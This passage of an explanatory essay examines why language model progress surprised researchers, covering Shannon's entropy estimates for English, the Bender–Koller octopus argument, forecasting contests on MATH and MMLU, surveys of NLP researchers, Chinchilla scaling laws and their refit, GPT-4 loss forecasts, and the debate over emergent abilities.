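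His debate with Yudkowsky in November 2024, which lasted more than four hours, was mostly about other topics. The contents list for MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024) has headings on consciousness, computational irreducibility and human extinction, but none on the regularity of language. New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), a listener's short account, also focuses on computation and AI risk. The claim about language may have come up in passing.

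### Words and the company they keep

Linguists looked for this kind of order long before large neural networks existed. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that one can describe a language by recording which elements occur in which surroundings. He observed that words that differ in meaning also tend to differ in their surroundings. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share fewer. Three years later, the British linguist J. R. Firth expressed a similar idea: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

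Someone who has never met the word "zebble" might read that a village brews zebble from barley, that a guest ordered a second glass of zebble, and that too much zebble gave him a headache. The reader would then know roughly what zebble is, without having seen or tasted any. Wolfram's plots of how networks represent words show the same effect, with words of similar meaning lying close together.

Anyone who accepted this in 1957 had reason to expect that a machine could learn from text which words are alike. But writing a program or solving a word problem takes much more than knowing that "zebble" resembles "beer", and Harris's examples gave no indication of how much else a machine could learn the same way.

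### How much of English is redundant

Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, published in 1951, put a number on the order in text. He used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space. If all 27 symbols were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. Real English carries less, because some letters are common and earlier letters narrow down later ones. Shannon's measure was conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next letter that remains for a perfect predictor that knows a given number of earlier letters:

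F_N = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

Here b is a block of N − 1 letters and j is the letter that follows it. p(b, j) is the probability of b followed by j, and p(j | b) is the probability of j given that b has just appeared. Redundancy is the share of the original 4.75 bits that the predictor no longer needs. The table shows how redundancy grows as the predictor has more information.

| What the predictor knows | Bits per letter | Redundancy |
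|---|---|---|
| Only that there are 27 symbols | 4.75 | 0% |
| How common each symbol is | 4.03 | 15% |
| The previous letter as well | 3.32 | 30% |
| The previous two letters | 3.1 | 35% |
| Which words exist and how common each is | 2.14 | 55% |
| About 100 previous letters | 0.6 to 1.3 | 73% to 87% |

Shannon worked out the early rows from published frequency tables. No such tables existed for contexts of 100 letters, so he used a person as the predictor. The participant guessed each symbol until he got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times. The attempt counts preserve all the information in the text, because a second person who would make the same guesses in the same order could use them to reconstruct it.

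The guesses give only a range for the entropy, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second is right whenever the first fails. If the guesser faces the same 80:20 odds at every letter, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter. If 60% of the letters are certain and the other 40% are a coin toss between two candidates, it is 0.4 bits. Both cases produce the same record of guesses. Shannon's bounds of 0.6 and 1.3 bits come from applying the same reasoning to real guesses.

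The evidence behind Shannon's estimates of the entropy of English is thin. His main experiment used 100 short samples from one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he warned of considerable sampling error. Newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to predict. Mahoney later used simulations in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* to argue that the entropy is 1.1 bits per character or less, which would make English at least 77% redundant.

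Even with that uncertainty, the result shows that English is highly redundant. Researchers had known this for 70 years, so it is hard to attribute their surprise to not knowing that language was regular. Much of the redundancy also comes simply from which words exist and how often people use them. A predictor that has only this information gets from 4.75 bits per letter down to 2.14, which is between 63% and 76% of the whole reduction Shannon found. Grammar, meaning and subject matter together account for the rest, between 0.8 and 1.5 bits per letter.

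A redundancy figure also doesn't show what kind of pattern makes the text redundant. A book with every letter printed twice would be at least 50% redundant, but a network would learn nothing useful from the repetition.

### Regular does not mean learnable

A sequence can follow a short, exact rule that no practical learner will find. Cryptographic generators depend on this. A typical one expands a secret key of, say, 256 random bits into millions of bits that look like coin tosses. The program is short, and anyone with the key can predict every bit, so the sequence is extremely regular. Without the key, no known efficient method predicts the next bit noticeably better than chance, although nobody has proved that none exists.

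A pattern is regular if a short description is enough to generate it. It is learnable if a given kind of learner can acquire it from a realistic amount of data and computation. The output of a cipher with a 256-bit key is regular but not learnable. With a few hundred bits of output, a learner could in principle try every key until one fitted, but there are 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 10⁷⁷, so the search would never finish.

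Wolfram's standard example of simple rules producing complicated results is rule 30, a tiny program with very complex output. He says designers build neural networks to limit this effect, which makes training harder. Such networks can therefore succeed only where the patterns are fairly shallow, and he takes their success with language as a sign that its patterns are shallow.

Unlike a cipher, a language has to be learnable by children, or it would die with its speakers. This means at least one kind of learner can find its regularities. But children also have bodies, parents and things to point at, so their success doesn't guarantee that a network could learn language from text alone.

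The more important difference is that partial knowledge helps in predicting language. A network that has learned only that "u" usually follows "q" already predicts English slightly better, whereas someone who has guessed half the bits of a key correctly still can't predict the output. In Branwen's account of training, each further thing the network learns, from letter frequencies to consistent pronouns, lowers the loss a little more. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it can gradually approach the patterns of language but not a secret key.

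With these replies, the claim survives in a narrower form. Language has regularities that a transformer can acquire gradually from text.

### Counting words in two trillion tokens

Earlier language models were trained on text with the same regularities. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes models that counted word sequences to help translation systems choose natural wording. They were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens, and the largest stored 300 billion different word sequences, which is more than the number of parameters in ChatGPT. By Wolfram's account, ChatGPT learned from a few hundred billion words, so the 2007 models used several times as much text. They were useful in translation, but they could not be relied on to carry out tasks described in plain English.

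Counting models look only at the last few words. If that sequence never appeared in the training text, the model drops the earliest word and tries again with the shorter sequence, which makes its prediction less reliable. One method of doing this that requires little computation is called Stupid Backoff. What a counting model records about "the vet examined the cat" doesn't help it predict "the vet treated the kitten", because its table doesn't record that cats and kittens are alike. It also can't use an instruction at the top of a page to predict words much further down.

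The surprise is hard to explain by language alone, because English did not become more regular between 2007 and 2020. The models changed over that period, and people became willing to use more computation to train them.

A defender of Wolfram can answer that a regularity may be real, and may explain why transformers succeed, even if a counting model misses it. The regularities that matter probably involve similarities between words, or connections across more than a few words, since a counting model cannot use either. This reply is fair, but it gives up part of the original claim, because to foresee GPT-3, a linguist in 2007 who knew about all these regularities would still have needed to know what kind of learner was coming.

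### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different doubt in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that even a network that found every regularity in text would not have learned what any of it means. They distinguish form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation, so it could become fluent without understanding anything.

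They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can get by with praise, because it has seen how such exchanges usually go. Then a bear attacks her, and she grabs some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller think it would have nothing useful to send back.

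Julian Michael replied the same year in the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, which questioned how cleanly form and meaning can be separated. Branwen's argument about prediction supports this doubt and does not depend on a definition of meaning, because what writers know and intend affects what they write. Someone who writes "I dropped the glass" is more likely to mention a broom next than someone who writes "I dropped the pillow," so a predictor with some internal stand-in for fragility will do better than one without it.

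The octopus also had much less to learn from than a language model does. It had only two people's conversation, while the web includes survival manuals, physics lessons and many accounts of meeting bears. When a modern model gives sensible advice about bears, it shows that learning mainly from text can take a system well beyond small talk, but it therefore doesn't refute the example as Bender and Koller wrote it. Whether the system understands bears depends on the definition of understanding, and under theirs, no number of good answers would be enough.

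That dispute matters less than it might seem for explaining the surprise, because it was the good answers that researchers had failed to forecast. The objection has more force against Wolfram's step from laws of language to laws of thought. His semantic grammar would accept the elephant's trip to the Moon, and he wrote that ChatGPT, without outside tools, produces things that "sound right". Rules about what people can sensibly say don't determine which of those things are true, or how to work out something that nobody has written down.

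### What the claim has to predict

It is easy to call a subject regular after a network has mastered it. *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, an article in IAI's philosophy magazine, suggests that language models have revealed natural language to be "self-predicting". This term only restates what needs explaining, which is that models can predict language.

A useful version of the view would have to identify the regularities it relies on and use them to predict something measurable, before anyone looks at how well a network did. Candidates include word order, similarity between words and the links between distant parts of a text, and they may not matter equally. If word order matters, networks should learn less well from text that lacks its usual order, which experiments on learning grammar can test. If distant links matter, the rate at which they weaken with distance should help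 predict how quickly loss falls as the training data grows. Researchers have begun to measure the exponents involved.

Such predictions must also be falsifiable. If a network learned an artificial language without the supposedly crucial regularity as easily as it learned English, that regularity was not what made English easy. Testing Wolfram's claim requires training the same learner on languages that differ only in the regularity in question. The comparison between the 2007 models and GPT-3 is not such a test, because the learner changed while the language stayed much the same.

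## Who was surprised, and by what

Once ChatGPT was famous, researchers could easily misremember what they had expected of it. Forecasts written beforehand are better evidence, because they record what someone expected and how confident they were. Machine learning researchers rarely made any, so much of the evidence comes from people who forecast as a hobby or a job, and most of it concerns benchmark scores.

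### A contest over exam scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Forecasters predicted how well the best AI system would do on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a blog post on whether experts had seen the progress coming, concentrates on the two benchmarks that tested language models. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which Gopher did so much better than its smaller versions. MATH consists of contest problems for strong high-school students, with no answer options to choose from. When MATH came out in early 2021, the best model solved about 7% of the problems.

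| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The formula for a language model's loss on a token can also measure a person's surprise. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, the surprise is −log₂ p bits. This is one bit for an event the forecaster gave a 50% chance, such as a coin landing heads, and 6.6 bits for one given a 1% chance.

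On both MATH and MMLU, the result was above the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance of containing it. Such a range normally leaves 5% at each end, so they gave a score that high less than a 5% chance, which means at least 4.3 bits of surprise. The surprise was probably much larger for MATH, because they had considered even a score of 20% extremely unlikely.

Hypermind's website may have contributed to the errors, since it limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that a wider range might have let his MMLU forecast include the actual result, but probably not his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a MATH forecast without this limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

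The MATH result depended on a single paper. Minerva, the model that scored 50%, appeared on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. Until then, the best published score was about 7%, although there was an unpublished result of around 20%. The forecasters had expected 13%, so they would have looked too optimistic if the paper had come out in July. Even with a short delay, progress would have been about three years ahead of their longer-term forecast, which had the best score reaching 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high.

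The creators of MATH expected slow progress because accuracy had risen very slowly as models grew. They concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would take better algorithms as well as larger models. Minerva did rely on more than size. It had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical writing, wrote out its working, and gave the answer it reached most often over many attempts. The benchmark's creators were arguably right that better methods were needed, but those methods turned out to be easy to find.

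In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland (2022) writes that one of his mistakes was underestimating how many easy improvements people would find as many more of them worked on language models after GPT-3. He had also paid too little attention to the history of similar tests. Models had passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, about a year and a half after its release.

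Forecasters may also have misjudged how hard the problems were. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post went through MATH and concluded that many, perhaps most, of the questions were routine exercises. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%, but they had one hour for 20 problems and had to do every calculation by hand. If the problems were easier than they looked, some of the surprise came from overestimating their difficulty and had little to do with language models.

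### Better forecasts a year later

After this failure, Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports the results. The best score on MATH was 69.6%, slightly lower than he had expected, and the best score on MMLU was 86.4%, somewhat higher. Both were well within the range he had predicted. The combined forecast from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was slightly more accurate than his.

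The Hypermind forecasters missed again on MMLU. They failed to foresee GPT-4, and their middle estimate of 72.5% was also lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt had pointed out should be possible by simply combining two published systems, Minerva and Chinchilla.

Steinhardt's success is evidence against the idea that language models are inherently unpredictable, at least on benchmarks a year ahead. He looked at recent trends, listed the improvements people were likely to make and guessed how much each would add. He had no new theory of language or training to draw on. But this evidence comes from only two questions, and he notes that researchers who choose to publish forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

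Some people were not surprised because they already knew the results. One participant in the Hypermind contest wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's post that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The public's surprise in March 2023 was partly a result of company secrecy.

### The tournament and the Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four results in AI. The table adds the surprise in bits.

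| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% (2.2 bits) | 9.3% (3.4 bits) |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% (2.0 bits) | 7.2% (3.8 bits) |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% (1.2 bits) | 20.1% (2.3 bits) |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% (3.5 bits) | 2.3% (5.4 bits) |

Even a good forecaster will accumulate some bits of surprise, because unlikely things sometimes happen. The experts' two bits on MMLU are a mild surprise, equal to tossing two heads in a row. The superforecasters' 5.4 bits on the Olympiad are closer to five or six heads in a row. The total of each column doesn't give the chance of missing all four questions, because the questions aren't independent. Someone who underestimates the pace of AI progress in general will probably be too low on all of them.

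Many of the superforecasters apparently weren't following the news. In the tournament's first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best score on MATH in 2024 would be above 55%, even though Minerva had just scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to foresee Minerva and that the experts may have done better only because they had heard of it in time. By the final round the superforecasters had raised their estimates, but these were still lower than the experts'.

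The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, so a general habit of caution can't explain their errors on AI. In the same tournament, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed.

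A simple rule that continued the current trend beat individual forecasters over the tournament's 38 resolved questions, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The rule may also be useful for AI, but its forecast depends on which trend is continued. The MATH paper tracked accuracy as models grew larger, and that trend pointed to slow progress. Lifland's example of SuperGLUE pointed to fast progress because it tracked how quickly models overtake a new test.

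Forecasts for the Olympiad show how much some people had to revise their expectations. Before the MATH result, Lifland's median estimate for an AI gold medal was 2047. Afterwards he changed it to 2033, and systems reached that level in 2025. None of them solved the hardest problem that year, but *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of one person's predictions for the year, reports that several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. Solving the hardest problem had been among that person's cautious, low-end predictions.

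Some forecasts also overestimated progress. Lifland mentions an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence that people had expected more progress than there was. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than a typical Metaculus question, but not enough to outweigh that finding. In the Hypermind contest, progress at recognising altered images fell short of the forecast. Later testing also revealed weaknesses. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine about a paper from late 2023 in which the latest GPT models seemed good at multiplication until the numbers had three or four digits. Some people who had never run such experiments asked her whether she had done them correctly.

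### Language against games and robots

If researchers were surprised because language is unusually regular, they should have underestimated progress in language more than progress elsewhere. The evidence mostly fits this. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning experts when AI would reach a long list of milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, their forecasts were reasonably good overall, but games and robotics advanced more slowly than they expected, and language, including programming, advanced faster. For example, they expected AI to write standard sorting programs in Python around 2026, but it could do so in 2021.

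AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, and the experts did worse. They expected AI to need years to write a high-school history essay, or to answer factual questions better than an expert when the answers were easy to find online. ChatGPT and GPT-4 reached such milestones within months.

Steinhardt's contest allows a closer comparison because it collected forecasts for text and vision on the same platform at the same time. The forecasts were 38 points too low on MATH and 10 points too low on MMLU. They were about 2 points too low on videos and about 4 points too high on altered images. The contrast is large, but it comes from only four benchmarks, and a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on another.

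Regularity alone doesn't explain why progress in language was faster than expected. Games are far more regular than English. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program can check every move, yet progress in games lagged behind the forecasts.

Language also comes with an enormous supply of text on the web, while no comparable record exists of how it feels to pick up an egg or tighten a screw. A forecaster who underestimated what networks can learn from abundant data would therefore have been more wrong about language than about robotics, even if the two were equally regular. Lifland's point about GPT-3 suggests that researchers also shifted their effort. When many researchers suddenly take up one kind of model, its scores will probably rise faster than anyone had projected from earlier years.

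The largest errors were in mathematics, which is hard to explain by the structure of natural language. The rules of algebra were already well known, and the MATH problems use fairly simple English. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by mid-2026 AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and that formal proof-checking programs had confirmed them. Yet when its author posted about this, several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write a publishable paper. If they were right, these systems by then had more difficulty explaining mathematics in ordinary prose than doing some of it.

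### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

From May to June 2022, after GPT-3 but before ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the academic field of language technology) for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe* (2022). They asked the researchers whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements about the field, then what share of their colleagues would agree, so that they could compare what researchers believed with what they thought their colleagues believed.

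One statement, a strong version of Sutton's bitter lesson, was that scaling up existing techniques with the computing power and data that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% of respondents agreed. On average, they had guessed that 47% would, which was the largest error on any question in the survey.

Respondents erred in the opposite direction about linguistics, underestimating support for each of three views by 12 to 19 percentage points. Half agreed that solving some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of how the parts of a sentence fit together. About as many thought it would require built-in biases designed by experts. And 61% thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would clearly draw on specific results from the past 50 years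 of linguistics or cognitive science.

The answers also surprised Michael and colleagues. They pointed out that the leading systems of the time seemed to take little from cognitive science beyond rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all more than 50 years old.

Someone could expect language models to become excellent and still doubt that they would solve practically every important problem, so the 17% doesn't show how many researchers saw ChatGPT coming. 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. The sample was also far from random. Michael and colleagues analysed 327 responses, from about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the field's main professional association, and many respondents had found the survey through Twitter.

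Even so, the results make it hard to argue that researchers had simply overlooked scale. Most knew the argument for it but didn't accept its strongest form, and they had heard so much about it that they overestimated its support almost threefold.

The answers also complicate the idea that researchers failed because they did not realise how much structure language has. A person who believes that language is full of intricate structure may well conclude that a system needs that structure built in, because a general network would never find it unaided. That person would have been wrong about GPT-3 despite being right about language, because they also needed to know whether a network could find the structure by itself.

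### The abilities people remember

Quanta Magazine's interviews with researchers, published in 2025, are weaker evidence of what anyone had expected, because the researchers already knew how the models had turned out. The interviews are more useful than benchmarks for learning which abilities struck people, since a benchmark measures only what its designers thought to include.

Christopher Potts, who chairs the linguistics department at Stanford, expected GPT-3 to fail at logic questions. When someone in his group got early access to the model, he planned to use such questions to show his colleagues that it had merely memorised the things that impressed them. After trying repeatedly, he had to admit to the group that it was "much more than a party trick."

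Callison-Burch was shocked by how many things GPT-3 could do. He tried the problems his recent doctoral students had written dissertations on, and he thought he could use it to reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. His crisis was as much about the value of that work as about language. Mooney was surprised by the design of the transformer.

Bowman had less reason to be shocked, because he had concluded from the leaderboard results after BERT that scale would largely determine how far the models got. He became interested in what would happen if the trend continued for a few years. He says others missed it because the people in industry who did much of the early work on scaling had never been close to academic language researchers, who regarded them as outsiders, and the two groups didn't talk much. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, saw the survey's statements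 at his first big conference in 2022 and thought the people behind them sounded like "nutcases". He dismissed people who believed in scale until ChatGPT came out a few months later.

Others were surprised by particular abilities. Nazneen Rajani, who had studied with Mooney, found it mind-boggling that one could teach GPT-3 a completely new task in three or four lines of ordinary language. Choi was surprised that GPT-3 was right about two-thirds of the time on common sense, where GPT-2 had been close to useless. Tal Linzen of New York University said that five or ten years earlier he would never have thought he could get a language model to do what he asked by typing an instruction. In 2023, Planned Obsolescence reported that GPT-4's programming and reasoning surprised many researchers even though they had already used ChatGPT.

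Hardly anyone in these accounts mentions grammar, perhaps because by 2020 they took it for granted that a large model would write correct sentences, or because correct sentences don't make an interesting story. They remember models that followed instructions, answered logic questions and did work that used to require a separate system. An explanation based on the regularity of language has to cover much more than syntax to account for these abilities.

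People with similar information about the transformer also disagreed about what it could become. Rajani first read about it in a reading group that Mooney ran. She and others thought it looked like a turning point, but she recalls that Mooney was unimpressed. That same summer, Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, was on a research team that considered looking into transformers and decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan."

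### Better methods or bigger budgets

Someone can underestimate a future model because they don't foresee better techniques, or because they don't foresee how much companies will spend. Steinhardt's review of his 2023 forecasts is one of the few attempts to separate the two. He estimated that the best score on MATH had risen by 18 percentage points in a year, and he divided the gain as follows:

| Source of the change | Percentage points |
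|---|---|
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | +4 |
| A larger model | +5 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Training on the model's own worked solutions | +8 |
| Less specialised training on mathematics | −1 |

His figures are guesses, since OpenAI had published little about how it built GPT-4. He attributed about 11 points to scale and to knowing how to divide resources between a bigger model and more data, and 8 to a new step in training. On MMLU, by contrast, nearly all the improvement seemed to come from scaling up. Forecasters could therefore go wrong about either methods or scale, depending on the test.

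The 8 points apparently came about partly by accident. Researchers trained GPT-4 on its own solutions to practice problems, keeping only those that reached the right answer. They only wanted it to put each step on a separate line, so that the steps would be easier to check. Similar training had raised another model's score on simpler word problems from 74% to 82%, so Steinhardt suspects that this training also made GPT-4 better at mathematics.

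Both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. According to a reader who looked up the full results, the experts started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussing the question. Planned Obsolescence found the forecast baffling and expected a single run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so the forecast allowed for little growth over the rest of the decade. Someone who believed it could have understood perfectly what larger models would do and still have expected far too little progress, because they would not have expected anyone to build those models.

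## What scaling laws predict, and why particular abilities escape them

If a forecaster in 2022 had known how much companies would spend on training, they could have used a scaling law to estimate how well the models would predict text. Using that estimate to predict the models' mathematics scores would have been much harder.

### The formula and a worked case

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how large a model should be for a given budget. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

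L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimated the other five numbers from their results.

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues take it to be the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, which cannot represent every pattern however long it trains. B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training, since the network has seen only D tokens and has had limited chances to adjust. The first extra loss shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, at rates determined by the exponents a and b.

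The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. It then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives:

Penalty for limited size: 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

Penalty for limited training: 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

Predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

These losses use natural logarithms, so a model that gave every correct token a probability of about 14% would have the same loss.

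Because the exponents are small, halving the part of the loss caused by limited model size takes almost 8 times as many parameters, and halving the part caused by limited training data takes about 12 times as much text.

The formula can also compare two ways of using the same amount of computation. Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, used roughly as much as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion training tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.99, which is 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, even though Chinchilla is a quarter of its size. Chinchilla did perform better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, to Gopher's 60%. But DeepMind could not have predicted the size of that exam gap from the formula, because a model can learn to get a rare reasoning word right while its average loss barely changes.

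Developers had trained Gopher and GPT-3 on so little text because they were following an earlier scaling law. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues had advised that a developer with 10 times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about 3.2 times. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments' use of one training schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Those who believed in scale in 2020 were right that the loss would keep falling, but they wasted a good deal of money by following the earlier law.

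### A dispute over the fit

The 2022 formula also needed correcting. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula to them. The table applies the original and refitted constants to Chinchilla, with rounded figures.

| Part of Chinchilla's loss | Original constants | Refitted constants |
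|---|---|---|
| Loss that remains for a perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.97 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. DeepMind's researchers had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The program that searched for the best constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this second mistake, which also explained why their reported margins of error were so small. Margins that small would have required some 600,000 training runs.

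The refitted constants support the original practical advice, which was to train a model like Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter. The original constants implied about 70, which didn't match the ratio DeepMind had used or the results of its two other methods.

The two versions predict losses for Chinchilla that differ by only 0.04, but they give different estimates of how much the model still had to learn. With the original constants, its loss was 0.25 above the best possible, and with the new ones it was 0.16 above. A formula can therefore predict loss well even if its value of E is a poor measure of how much of a text is truly random.

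Other researchers have questioned how reliable such fits are. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that papers often leave out the details needed to check them. The Chinchilla formula may not be the best one, either. In *Skaling* (2026), a rival formula had about a third of its error when the researchers extrapolated both to larger models in one large set of training runs, though it had hardly any advantage at the farthest extrapolation.

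Scaling laws describe well-trained models, and small models are hard to train well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied models with as few as 4 million parameters. With only 4 combinations of training settings tried for each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and an accurate one took 256. Good settings were easier to find for larger models. About 8% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Poor tuning may therefore explain some apparent failures of scaling laws.

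### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss used a formula with a single input, the amount of computation C:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of computation would remove. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the team fitted this formula to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The team measured loss on the company's own program code, which was not in the training data. They predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after its training began, without looking at any partial results, and the prediction was very accurate.

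The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which a model has to write a short Python function that works. The team looked at the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. It found that the average logarithm of this rate followed a simple curve:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

α and k are positive, so as computation grows, the left side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. This time the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

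The method works only if small models sometimes succeed. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and if a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, researchers have to run several hundred thousand attempts to estimate the rate. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

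The same report gives an example of a trend that would have misled anyone who extended it. The Hindsight Neglect task describes a gamble in which a good bet lost or a bad bet won by luck, and asks whether the person was right to take it, given the odds. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

OpenAI described no forecasts for GPT-4's well-known exam results, which would have been hard to guess from a single measure of progress. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored around the 10th percentile and GPT-4 around the 90th. Between the two models, the grade in advanced school calculus rose from 1 to 4 out of 5, the grade in English language stayed at 2, and the score on one school mathematics contest fell from 36 to 30 out of 150.

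### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing marking

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They examined GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and two Google models, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 abilities on their list.

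Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps may come from how researchers mark the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) calls this the mirage hypothesis. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and is marked correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20.

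| Accuracy on each token | Score if each token earns credit | Score if all 20 must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 82% |

The middle column rises steadily, but in the last column the ability seems to be missing and then rises sharply. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the argument in the same way and adds that researchers usually test only a few models, so they see a few widely separated points on the steep curve and conclude that the ability appeared suddenly.

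Short tests make this worse because researchers could easily record a very rare ability as absent. A model that gets 60% of tokens right would produce a perfect answer about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 1,000 questions.

Schaeffer's team tested the idea by rescoring four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which also accounts for how much probability the model gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

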